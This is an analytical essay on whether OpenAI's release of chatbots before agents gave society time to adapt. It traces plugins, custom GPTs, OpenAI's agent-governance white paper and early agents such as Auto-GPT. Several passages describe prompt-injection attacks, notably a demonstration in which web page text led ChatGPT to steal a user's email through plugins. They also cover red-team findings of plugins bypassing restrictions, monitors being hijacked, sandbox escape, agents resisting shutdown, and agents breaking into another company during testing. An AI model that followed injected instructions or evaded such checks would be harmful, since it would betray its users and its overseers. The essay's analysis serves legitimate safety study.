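# Whether releasing chatbots first bought time before AI agents

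## The argument for releasing chatbots before agents

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public, so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. OpenAI, which launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, became its best-known advocate. It argued that people, governments and researchers need time to get used to powerful AI, and that releasing weak systems early gives them some of that time.

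Developers have since moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that take actions, so there is now evidence to test that argument. If it was sound, the period when the public had only chatbots should have left people better prepared for agents than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI did not put it in quite those terms, so a fair test has to start with what the company did claim.

### Chatbots, tool use and agents

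A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot is such a model with an interface for conversation. For example, a chatbot can write a message asking a dentist to move an appointment, and the user then reads it, corrects the date if necessary, and sends it. In a chat-only release, a developer offers only a model that can return text to users but cannot itself act on other systems.

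Tool use is a model's ability to call outside software, such as a search engine or a booking service, usually within one exchange with a user. For example, a patient asks for an appointment on Tuesday, the model checks the surgery's booking system and offers two times, and it books the one the patient chooses.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a given goal over many steps with little or no human direction between them. If a person asks an agent to keep Thursdays free for the rest of the month, it might find a dental appointment in the calendar, cancel it, book another and write to the sister who had offered to drive. If the agent has misread the calendar, it will have cancelled the appointment before anyone checks.

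A chat model becomes an agent when it is given a scaffold, ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs back to it and executes them. Outsiders can write scaffolds too, so a developer does not fully control when agents arrive. A released model may have a capability overhang, meaning an ability that nobody has yet used and that can appear suddenly once someone does. ChatGPT was a mild case. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the interviewer Connie Loizos in January 2023 that programmers had had access to the underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI built a chatbot on it. He had expected somebody else to do it first.

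### What OpenAI claimed in 2023

OpenAI made the fullest early statement of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. The company defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each, because it thought a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. A gradual transition would also let people work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", it argued.

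OpenAI also wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan in the abstract. It preferred to release systems, watch the results and make corrections in a tight loop. By deploying weaker versions first, it hoped to reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get it right.

Altman made the same case in interviews throughout that year. In the interview with Loizos, he called ChatGPT very weak and imperfect, and said it was better to improve such a system gradually than to release a very powerful one suddenly. He told The Atlantic, for *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), that the company could have kept building in its own offices for five more years, but that the public would then have had no way to prepare for the shock. He always compares public releases with secret work followed by a sudden release. Nearly any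 schedule of public releases looks good by that comparison, so it does not show whether a slower schedule would have been even better.

In an interview with ABC News on 15 March 2023 about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, Altman repeated that people needed time to react and that it was important to learn lessons while the stakes were low. He did not share the fear, also discussed in the interview, of AI systems that make their own decisions and don't need humans. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) quotes him as saying, "It waits for someone to give it an input," and reports that he called ChatGPT a tool very much in human control. That was a fair description of ChatGPT at the time, but about a week later OpenAI announced plugins, which let it call outside services.

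OpenAI said that gradual release gives society time, that the stakes were low in early 2023, and that it meant to learn from weaker systems first, but it did not say that chatbots were a separate stage, that this stage would last for any given period, or that agents would wait until society had caught up. The idea that chatbots were a safe way to prepare for agents is a reconstruction. It uses the remark to ABC to explain why the stakes described in the February text were low, which is that the system does nothing until a person asks, and then only writes.

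The closest thing to an explicit staged plan seems to date from November 2023, when a journalist at OpenAI's first developer conference asked Altman which actions the company would let GPT-4 take on the internet. Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* reported that he considered clear, direct actions acceptable for now, but not anything that involved high-level planning. His answer separated tool use from agents, but it set no date for moving to agents and no test to pass beforehand. In his keynote the same day, Altman called gradual iterative deployment the best way to address the safety challenges of AI, a view that *Generative AI as Development Platform*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, endorsed.

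Altman had also commented on the order of the two technologies in the January interview. He recalled earlier research in which agents played games where they tried to deceive and kill each other, and he thought this could have gone badly. With a language model, people could describe in words the values they wanted it to follow. That is a reason to be glad that language models came before agents, but his remarks were not a promise to keep the two separate.

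### Five conditions

Call the time between the public release of chatbots and the arrival of usable agents the adaptation period. For the reconstructed argument to work, five things have to be true:

1. A chatbot's mistakes cost less than an agent's, because a person stands between the text and any action.
2. The adaptation period is long enough.
3. Governments, the public and safety researchers use it.
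4. What they learn from chatbots applies to agents.
5. Releasing chatbots does not itself shorten the period.

The conclusion that releasing chatbots first leaves the world better prepared for agents requires all of the argument's conditions to hold. If there were five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. The argument's conditions are not really independent (people are less likely to make use of a very short period, for example), so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the probability falls as conditions are added.

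Practising on chatbots makes sense only if they do less damage than agents. In the ABC interview Altman worried that chatbots could be used for large-scale disinformation and to write code for cyberattacks, but in both cases the person using the chatbot does the harm. He later said, in remarks carried by Windows Central, that an AI system's mistakes are "much higher stakes" once it can click around a person's computer, and he called this the most consequential safety challenge the company had yet faced. Developers can keep some of the chatbot's advantage by requiring user approval before an agent takes certain actions, but this helps only as long as users read what they approve.

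The time needed to adapt depends on who is adapting. A user can learn the habits of a chatbot in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to write a law and bring it into force. Altman gave differing accounts of how quickly society adapts. He told ABC that humanity adapts well to big technological shifts over a couple of generations, and that he worried most about some of them happening in a single-digit number of years. He had told Loizos that the Covid pandemic showed society adjusting faster than he would have thought. It is also hard to date the end of the period before agents. One common measure of progress towards agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It rises gradually, with no obvious point at which agents have arrived. Developers also run new models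 on their own systems before releasing them to the public, a practice known as internal deployment, so an agent can cause problems in the world before it has been announced.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) argued that OpenAI's behaviour already contradicted its reasoning. He wrote that a developer who wanted society to adjust step by step would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February, and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody had even partly adapted to any of these. His scheme is stricter than anything OpenAI had offered, and society may never be "fully adapted" to any technology. But it shows that a developer can release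 systems in small steps and still leave hardly any time between them.

The extra time may also go unused, because governments may wait for a crisis and companies may spend the months on their next product. OpenAI wrote in its February text that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress ought to rise, which offers a rough measure of whether the time is being used. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, told him that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models and would most like to understand those before the next generation came out.

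Even if everyone works hard, they may learn the wrong things. Much of the safety work on chatbots went into refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. An agent might decline such a request when it comes as a question, yet carry it out as a series of steps that each look harmless. Other dangers, such as prompt injection, hardly show up in chat. In a prompt injection attack, text that a model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model follows against its user's wishes. An attacker has few openings when the user types everything the model reads. Alexander guessed that OpenAI might have a related private reason for speed. Researchers who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful for controlling advanced AI, so perhaps it is better to hurry through the weak systems and spend the time on strong ones. Anyone who accepts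 that argument must also accept that years spent with chatbots are worth rather little as preparation.

The last condition, and the easiest to overlook, is that releasing chatbots must not bring agents closer by more time than people gain from having chatbots to learn from. A popular chatbot attracts money, talent and rivals, which all speed up the development of agents. Alexander wrote that fun chatbots "burn timeline". He pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and a change in a forecast is weak evidence about its cause. The condition applies whether or not ChatGPT did set off a race, which is a question for the historical record.

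Even if no safety technique had carried over from chatbots to agents, millions of people would still have learned from chatbots that a fluent answer may be false, which is of some use when an agent reports that it has finished a job. But the defence of early release depends on the stronger claim that releasing chatbots first made agents safer to introduce, and that claim would fail.

### The proviso and Nate Soares's comments

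OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift at some point, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The downsides it listed were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. The company therefore recognised that release might reduce the time available. But it gave no threshold and named no one outside the company who would judge when the balance had shifted. Alexander compared the statement to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. He still welcomed the commitments, but asked for firmer ones with stated triggers. Some developers have since moved in that direction. Anthropic, for example, has AI Safety Levels (ASL), which require stronger safeguards for models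 that could pose more danger.

Before publication, Altman shared a draft with Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares later published the comments he had sent back. He found the proviso too vague to understand and asked for more detail. In the draft, the sentence ended at "our plans". The published version adds "around continuous deployment", which clarifies which plans would change but not what would prompt the change.

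Soares agreed with much of the text, including its call for more caution as systems come closer to AGI, but he disagreed outright on deployment. He thought that releasing a series of weak systems would not help with the problems humanity gets only one try at solving. He also thought it would not smooth out the sharp changes he expected, because those had little to do with companies' release schedules. The policy struck him as a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work at the frontier. He argued that there were other ways to learn from a model, such as studying its internal workings, and that if progress in capability stopped at once, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on. His overall impression was that Altman had adjusted the wording to accommodate more points of view without engaging with the arguments.

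Soares denied one of the five conditions, that the lessons carry over, but he was thinking of systems far beyond the agents that companies sell today. A smooth transition from chatbots to ordinary agents would not refute him, since he could reply that the hard part is still ahead. Problems during that transition would count heavily against OpenAI, because by the company's own account this was one of the easy steps.

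### The 2025 restatement and the dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once imagined AGI arriving at a sudden moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment, in the company's words, "aids rather than opposes safety". If progress instead came in a leap, early systems would teach little about later ones, though extreme caution with weak models would at least be practice for handling later ones.

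This is OpenAI's clearest statement of the condition that lessons carry over, though in the same post it qualified this by writing that insights from earlier models or other training methods are useful but "not definitive" for future ones. OpenAI also made the proviso more specific. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company might test it in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. By this time OpenAI also counted agents among the dangers, and one of the post's examples of misaligned AI is a system that acts on a user's behalf with unintended bad consequences.

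Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, identified the weakness in this argument in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's next systems would differ so little from its last. The step from chat to action is an obvious candidate for a large difference. An agent's underlying model may be almost the same as a chatbot's, and may score only slightly higher on tests of knowledge, but the agent can go wrong in different kinds of ways.

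In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), MIRI rejected the basic premise of the approach. It argued that, given a decent chance that superintelligence causes human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait, whereas OpenAI had treated it as a reason to press on and learn along the way. The two sides differ here over how bad the worst mistake could be, which matters because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors.

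The sharpest dispute was over OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. In the 2025 post, the company described this as excessive caution by people who expected AGI to come suddenly. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI during the release and later headed its policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He wrote that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that no part of the decision rested on the idea of a sudden AGI. Nolan reported that Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof, because the post seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist and to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts on them, and "otherwise,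 just keep shipping".

The documents from 2019 support Brundage. Six months into the process, OpenAI published what it had learned so far, including that people can find synthetic text convincing and that more than five groups had already replicated the model. When it released the largest version, it wrote that although others had released larger models in the meantime, it had kept to its original plan in order to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The wording of the 2025 post is a further small sign. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the post as saying that OpenAI "didn't release the model", while the version on the company's site reads "initially didn't release". If OpenAI added "initially" afterwards, it conceded part of Brundage's point.

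The dispute matters for agents because GPT-2 is the one early case in which OpenAI did something close to what Alexander later asked for. It made a partial release, paused for study, and then made a fuller release. A company that remembers this as an overreaction will be slower to do it again. Brundage's point about proof also applies to the proviso. A promise to change course when the balance shifts means little if it takes overwhelming evidence to establish that the balance has shifted.

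Developers' confidence has varied since. In December 2025 Altman said on American television that he worried about the rate of change and that one could imagine the industry failing to give people time to adapt, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company during testing, he expected future releases to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). That comes close to invoking the proviso OpenAI had written three and a half years earlier.

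The argument that chatbots were a low-stakes rehearsal is now being made about agents. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described agents as the next phase after chatbots, as Varanasi reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen*. In May 2026 he called the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The argument was attractive for chatbots because someone had to read a chatbot's answer before anything happened, which is not true of agents.

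## ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs, 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for its first 113 days it could only return text. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services during a conversation. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement, listed twelve outside services, including the travel site Expedia, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the office messaging app Slack. OpenAI also added its own web browser and code interpreter. It presented the launch as iterative deployment, in which it would let people in gradually and study how they used plugins and what safety problems came up.

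OpenAI kept ChatGPT to chat alone for 113 days, and most users had a chat-only version for longer because OpenAI first offered plugins to a small number of developers and paying subscribers. Programmers hardly had a chat-only stage. OpenAI already sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and anyone with access could write a scaffold that acted on the model's output. OpenAI noted in the plugin announcement that many developers were already trying similar ideas.

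### How a plugin worked

A language model can write instructions, but some other process has to carry them out, and plugins supplied that process. A company that wanted ChatGPT to use its service first wrote a manifest, a short file that describes the service. The manifest for OpenAI's example, a to-do list manager, contained one description for people ("Manages your TODOs!"), another for the model, and a link to a specification of the requests the service accepts.

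After a user turned the plugin on, OpenAI inserted the description into the prompt, the text a model reads before it replies. Users could not see the inserted text, according to documentation that a developer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* When the user asked for something relevant, the model wrote a request in the specified format. ChatGPT's software sent the request to the company's server, which acted on it and returned a result. The model then used the result in its reply.

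The software developer Simon Willison had a plugin running within a day. *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data hosted in Datasette* (Willison, 2023) describes how he connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his tool for publishing databases online. In the plugin's description, he told the model in a few sentences that it could query a database in SQL, a standard database language. He then asked which of Datasette's own plugins were the most popular. Although the description had not mentioned stars or popularity, the model wrote a query for the five plugins that the most users had starred. The server returned their names and star counts, and ChatGPT turned these into a readable list.

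The plugin also made errors that matter more once a chatbot can take actions. The model kept trying a command that Datasette does not allow, so Willison repeatedly added the prohibition to his description (he later suspected that ChatGPT had not been rereading his changes). Worse, it sometimes made up answers after looking up the real ones. Willison guessed that ChatGPT was cutting off long results and filling in what was missing. When a plugin only reads data, this error gives the user a false answer, as a chatbot might, but it could produce a wrong booking if the plugin can make reservations.

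### The limits of March 2023

OpenAI allowed its own browser to send only GET requests, the kind that fetch a page. The browser could look up the price of a flight but could not submit a form to buy the ticket. OpenAI explained that transactions offer more openings for security and safety problems, and it claimed only that the limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some of the risks. The browser also searched through Microsoft's Bing, which filtered out problematic content, and showed users which sites it had visited so they could check its answers.

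The code interpreter let ChatGPT write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access and a cap on computing resources. OpenAI wanted to prevent AI-generated code from having unintended effects in the real world. It admitted that the sandbox would be more useful with internet access, but called blocking it the right initial tradeoff. By 2025, OpenAI was selling agents that filled in forms on live websites.

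Besides fetching pages, plugins could perform what OpenAI called "safe, constrained actions" in response to a user's explicit request. OpenAI warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions, but gave no separate reason for requiring a request. The user did not have to specify the action, because the model chose the plugin and wrote the call. According to the documentation quoted on the forum, developers had to ask the user to confirm POST requests, which send data to a service. OpenAI left outside developers to build this early form of user approval.

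Finally, OpenAI limited who could use plugins. It wanted to learn from a small group before admitting more people, a decision based partly on its own testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned how well the company enforced this limit. His *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023) reported that anyone could reveal more than 80 unannounced plugins by deleting one parameter from a request, and that only client-side checks prevented their use.

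OpenAI had tested plugins with a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly what plugins were doing. It did not say how often the attacks had worked, or how many still worked with the safeguards in place.

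Mowshowitz took this to mean that the testers had found plenty of problems while looking for the wrong kind. They had found at least one problem of the right kind. In May 2023, Willison (2023) described a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which text on a web page led ChatGPT to retrieve a user's latest email through one plugin and send it out through another, which loaded a web address containing the stolen text. Fetching a page can therefore leak data, which is one reason OpenAI was right not to claim that a fetch-only browser removed the risk.

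### The objection about Zapier

One of the twelve services was Zapier, which links other apps together so that, for example, an incoming email can create an entry in a spreadsheet. The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had contradicted itself by cutting the code interpreter off from the internet for safety while partnering with Zapier to give ChatGPT more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

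OpenAI's announcement described third-party plugins as a "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world. This was partly justified, because a plugin accepts only the requests in its specification and the user has to switch it on first, whereas code with an open internet connection can send anything anywhere. A to-do plugin can do little harm beyond messing up the user's to-do list. But this protection depends on the list of possible actions being short. It barely applied to Zapier, one of OpenAI's first plugin partners, whose list covered a large part of what people do on a computer at work.

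One person who replied to davidad argued that the model was not an agent and had no goals, so connecting it to things might be dangerous, as a self-driving car is, but could not lead to AI taking over the world. That may well have been true of the 2023 models, but email can be stolen through a model that has no goals. Another person asked what plugins made possible that the API had not.

Mowshowitz thought this second question was a good one. He conceded that users could already build everything OpenAI was offering, but said that people who could not program would now use and trust these connections, that developers had more reason to build them, and that everyone might fall into bad habits. OpenAI could also train the model to use plugins well, which outsiders could not easily do. It had already done this for the software company Wolfram, another launch partner, which explained that ChatGPT's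 training had taught it when to call Wolfram's plugin. Plugins therefore changed what ordinary users were likely to do much more than they changed what was technically possible.

The launch supports the first condition of the argument for releasing chatbots before agents, that a chatbot's mistakes do less harm than an agent's. OpenAI's limits make sense only on that assumption, because each either put a barrier between the model's text and the world or reduced the number of people exposed. But if a chatbot's mistakes did less harm because a person stood between the model and the world, the stakes began to rise in March 2023, when the model still could not reliably report what it had just read in a database.

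Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, also asked that spring whether people could pause before scrambling to integrate language models everywhere in the economy. Willison (2023) quoted him in April as warning that the technology was immature and that carelessness would lead to "a lot of correlated failures". A post on the forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end*, went further and predicted that businesses would soon depend so heavily on these integrations that there would be "no way back".

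As a forecast about plugins, this was wrong. By June 2023 Altman had reportedly said that plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Willison agreed. He used OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day, but had not kept using any third-party plugin. OpenAI closed plugins to new conversations in March 2024 and shut down the remaining ones in April, according to a notice from Zapier. In the notice, Zapier directed customers to custom GPTs, OpenAI's replacement, where it offered actions in more than 6,000 apps. Withdrawing plugins was easy, but it did not end ChatGPT's access to outside apps.

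Weak demand for plugins eases the worry that they would do damage, but it is a problem for the adaptation argument because people learn little from a tool they don't use.

### The developer day of November 2023

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs at its first developer conference. These are versions of ChatGPT that users customize with instructions and files, and can also set up to take actions on other companies' services. Platformer's reporter built a copy-editing GPT without writing code, by describing what he wanted to OpenAI's GPT-building tool. He did not consider it an agent, because it took no actions on his behalf.

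In an on-stage demonstration, an OpenAI employee used a GPT linked to Zapier to search her calendar for scheduling conflicts and then send a message about one of them in Slack. This was closer to an agent than a typical plugin call in March, which looked something up or did one thing, because the model read from one service, picked out what mattered and wrote to another. Users still had some control over such a GPT. According to Zapier's instructions, each user had to connect their own accounts and could disable an action or revoke access at any time.

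OpenAI gave developers the Assistants API, a set of tools for building applications on its models. *Generative AI as Development Platform* described the new functions as a way to build agent-style applications that reason about a task and carry out a sequence of actions to complete it. The new model, GPT-4 Turbo, could take in 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, four times the previous maximum and enough for a book, so an application could keep track of much more material as it worked.

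Altman made his keynote claim about the value of "gradual iterative deployment" for safety in this context. DeepLearning.AI agreed on the basis of "the evidence to date", which then came from a year of ChatGPT and less than eight months of plugins that had not caught on. In December, OpenAI (2023) similarly wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a document on how it would track catastrophic risks, that practical experience with iterative deployment had enabled it to improve its safety infrastructure. That is plausible, and the confirmation step for plugins may be an example, but it does not show that the experience was sufficient for agents or that OpenAI would have learned less on a slower schedule.

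The distinction Altman drew to Platformer between direct actions and high-level planning is hard to apply even to that day's announcements. Checking a calendar and messaging a colleague might count as two direct actions or as a very small plan. The Assistants API gave outside developers components for building longer sequences of actions. If developers could not get far mainly because GPT-4 was bad at planning, as Altman could argue, that limit would disappear as models improved unless OpenAI had another way to enforce it.

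### OpenAI's practices for agents

The following month OpenAI published a white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, about the kind of system Altman had ruled out for the time being. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could so far complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, but that no clear line separates such a system from an agent. They treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It increases with the complexity of a system's goals and surroundings, its ability to adapt to the unexpected and its ability to work with little supervision. If they are right, there is no obvious point at which a developer would stop and ask whether society is ready.

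The paper's main concern was who should be responsible when an agent does harm. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping himself, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others unless they have agreed in advance what each should do. As a starting point for such an agreement, the paper proposed seven practices and listed unanswered questions about each.

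The first practice is to test whether an agent is suitable for its task. This is harder than testing a chatbot because small errors compound. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Shavit and colleagues suggested testing the parts of a task separately, but saw few better options than running the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. They did not know how much testing would be enough, or which failures no test would reveal.

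The paper also recommended requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and completely banning some others, such as controlling weapons. A user who has to approve many actions will approve each one quickly, so the paper asked how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" and mentioned minimum review times as one possibility. Bans also have loopholes. An agent that is allowed to send email, for example, could persuade a person to do something the agent is banned from doing. Sandboxes might close some of these loopholes, but the paper expressed doubt that existing ones could hold highly capable agents, and it asked how anyone could test a sandbox without risking the agent's escape.

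The third practice is to give agents cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, and to have them ask when a goal is unclear. An agent that asks too often is tiresome and may require users to share private information. The paper left open what an agent should do when its defaults conflict, and whether the model's developer or the company deploying it is responsible for setting them.

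Users should also be able to see a log of an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes out. But Shavit and colleagues cited early evidence that models do not always rely on their written reasoning, and an agent may produce thousands of words for each action. They therefore proposed a fifth practice, in which a second AI system monitors the first. Using the same model as the monitor could double the running costs, and a prompt injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. It also remained unclear how to verify a monitor, especially one less capable than the agent.

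The sixth practice would give each agent an identifier that leads back to a responsible person, at least for high-stakes dealings such as financial transactions. Criminals would have a strong incentive to forge these identifiers, and the paper asked whether existing systems for verifying websites could be adapted to verify agents.

Finally, a user should always be able to switch an agent off. But if the user stops an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, two people are left expecting a meeting that may never happen, so the agent should prepare a message to invitees before it starts. The paper also raised the questions of how to ensure that any other agents an agent has launched stop too, and when, if ever, an agent should be allowed to prevent its own shutdown.

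The paper stressed that these measures would be insufficient even for the systems of 2023. It did not cover how to protect agents against hijacking, which it said would probably require new practices. OpenAI's red team had reported prompt injection before plugins launched, so nine months of deployment had confirmed an important problem but had not produced a standard defence. The paper also discussed the correlated failures that Leike had warned about. If a lender's chatbot fails on 1% of loan applications, a few employees can handle those cases, but if every chatbot fails at once, lending stops.

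The second condition of the argument, that the adaptation period is long enough, looks doubtful here. The period was not over in December 2023, and to its credit, OpenAI had used some of it to ask good questions about agents before they were widely available. But it only began asking them a year after ChatGPT's release, and the paper described the evaluation of agents as a field with "more questions than answers". The paper also predicted that competition would shorten the available time, because a company that believes its rival is using unsupervised agents will feel pressure to do the same.

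*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found that leading developers and major platforms had independently adopted similar controls for agents, which is progress since the white paper. But it still called managing risks from agents a nascent field, and said governance lagged behind the way people grant and adjust agents' autonomy. If the field was still in that state after more than two and a half years of further work, neither 113 days of chat alone nor the whole of 2023 could have been enough to prepare for agents.

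## Auto-GPT in 2023 and OpenClaw in 2026: agents built by outsiders

OpenAI could decide what ChatGPT was allowed to do, but had much less control over what other people built on its models. A week before OpenAI announced plugins, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company in Edinburgh, began testing whether GPT-4 could run a business on its own. The experiment became Auto-GPT, one of the first agents that the general public could try. Less than three years later another lone programmer, also without training a model, published OpenClaw, which spread faster and worked much better.

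### The agent loop

A language model writes one reply and then stops, so a scaffold has to call it repeatedly. The scaffold first sends the model a goal, a list of commands it can use (such as searching the web or saving a file) and a summary of what has happened so far. The model replies with a plan and one command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the summary and sends everything back, and the model chooses its next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the user stops the process.

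Auto-GPT asked the user for a name, a role and up to five goals. The prompt had a section summarizing the agent's history, which at the first step read "I was created" because there was nothing to summarize yet, according to Grootendorst in *Decoding Auto-GPT*. GPT-4 then had to answer under the headings thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism, speak and action. The criticism heading was there to make the model look for faults in its own work, and the scaffold carried out the action. The format follows ReAct, a prompting method from 2022 in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and using a tool. Weng (2023) treated planning as the first component of any such agent, because a complicated task has many steps and the agent needs to know what they are.

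BabyAGI, a rival from the same weeks, was simpler still. It kept a to-do list. One prompt carried out the top task, another added tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* put the original code at under 150 lines, against about 7,300 for Auto-GPT. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that BabyAGI's author, Yohei Nakajima, was mainly a venture investor and new to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. His first version did not execute anything, but other developers soon published versions that acted on the internet.

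In one early run, a user gave Auto-GPT a job that involved allocating an investment portfolio. The model planned to search for information on the state of the financial market and then analyse what it found. Under "criticism" it wrote that it should not rely too heavily on one source. It searched, looked at the results, and searched again for the best-performing stocks and funds. It then downloaded a Forbes article and repeatedly tried to download it again. When the user told it to find some mutual funds worth buying, it went back to the same article.

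Auto-GPT often got stuck like this. Developers blamed its memory, since an agent that does not know what it has already done is likely to repeat it. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher then at OpenAI, pointed to GPT-4's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Self-criticism also achieved little in the Forbes run, because nothing in the loop made the model follow its own sensible warning about relying on one source.

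Every step also cost money. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per thousand tokens that GPT-4 read and 6 cents per thousand that it wrote. At those rates, a step that sent 6,000 tokens and got 500 back cost 21 cents, and fifty such steps cost more than $10, whether or not they made progress. One user quoted in Analytics India Magazine complained of paying for an agent that was stuck in a loop.

### Two dates for Auto-GPT

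GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Accounts date Auto-GPT's release to either 16 or 30 March. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates the first version, which Richards then called EntrepreneurGPT, to 16 March. Brevis Research's *AutoGPT*, an anonymous compilation, cites GitHub's record that the code repository was created the same day. On 30 March Richards posted a demonstration on Twitter and invited people to try the program, and Kahn says Richards uploaded it that day. GitHub's record does not show whether outsiders could see the code from the start. The safest conclusion is that the project began two days after GPT-4's release and that the public heard of it within sixteen days of that release. Nakajima published BabyAGI on 2 April, three days after Richards's demonstration.

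The demonstration attracted little notice at first. On 1 April Richards announced that Auto-GPT could now write and run its own code. Brevis Research counted 4.2 million views of that post. Karpathy shared it the next day and called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering. By 14 April about 49,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, which is similar to bookmarking it.

The idea of language-model agents was older than ChatGPT. In 2021, according to Latent Space, a programmer showed GPT-3 operating a web browser to buy a pair of AirPods. GPT-4 made the results good enough to excite people who would never have tried GPT-3.

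Once OpenAI sold access to a capable model through an API, it could not keep that model chat-only. The scaffold runs on somebody else's computer, and each call it makes is an ordinary request for text. OpenAI could have closed the accounts of people it caught running agents, but it would first have had to tell their requests apart from everyone else's. It could also have refused to sell API access, but that would have cut off every harmless application too. To keep a release strictly chat-only, a developer has to offer the model only through its own website and monitor how people use it even there.

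### Why the agents of 2023 were weak

If OpenAI could not prevent agents, the obvious explanation for why there were hardly any useful ones in 2023 is that GPT-4 was too unreliable over many steps. Time horizons measure this kind of reliability. But release policy may also have contributed, because OpenAI did not give everyone GPT-4 immediately. Creative Collaboration's *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023) noted that the GPT-4 API had gone to beta testers. People without access had to run Auto-GPT on the older GPT-3.5, and at least one reviewer who compared the two models got a thinner report from GPT-3.5.

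However, even the people who had GPT-4 mostly did not have agents that worked, so access was not the main obstacle. One user wrote on Reddit that Auto-GPT had completed none of the tasks he requested. New Atlas' *The insane promise* examined claims that the program had built a whole website and typically found a contact form with a font and a coloured background. *Sparks of AGI*, an early assessment of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, named planning as a notable weakness. In December 2023, OpenAI's own white paper on agents still described GPT-4 as limited.

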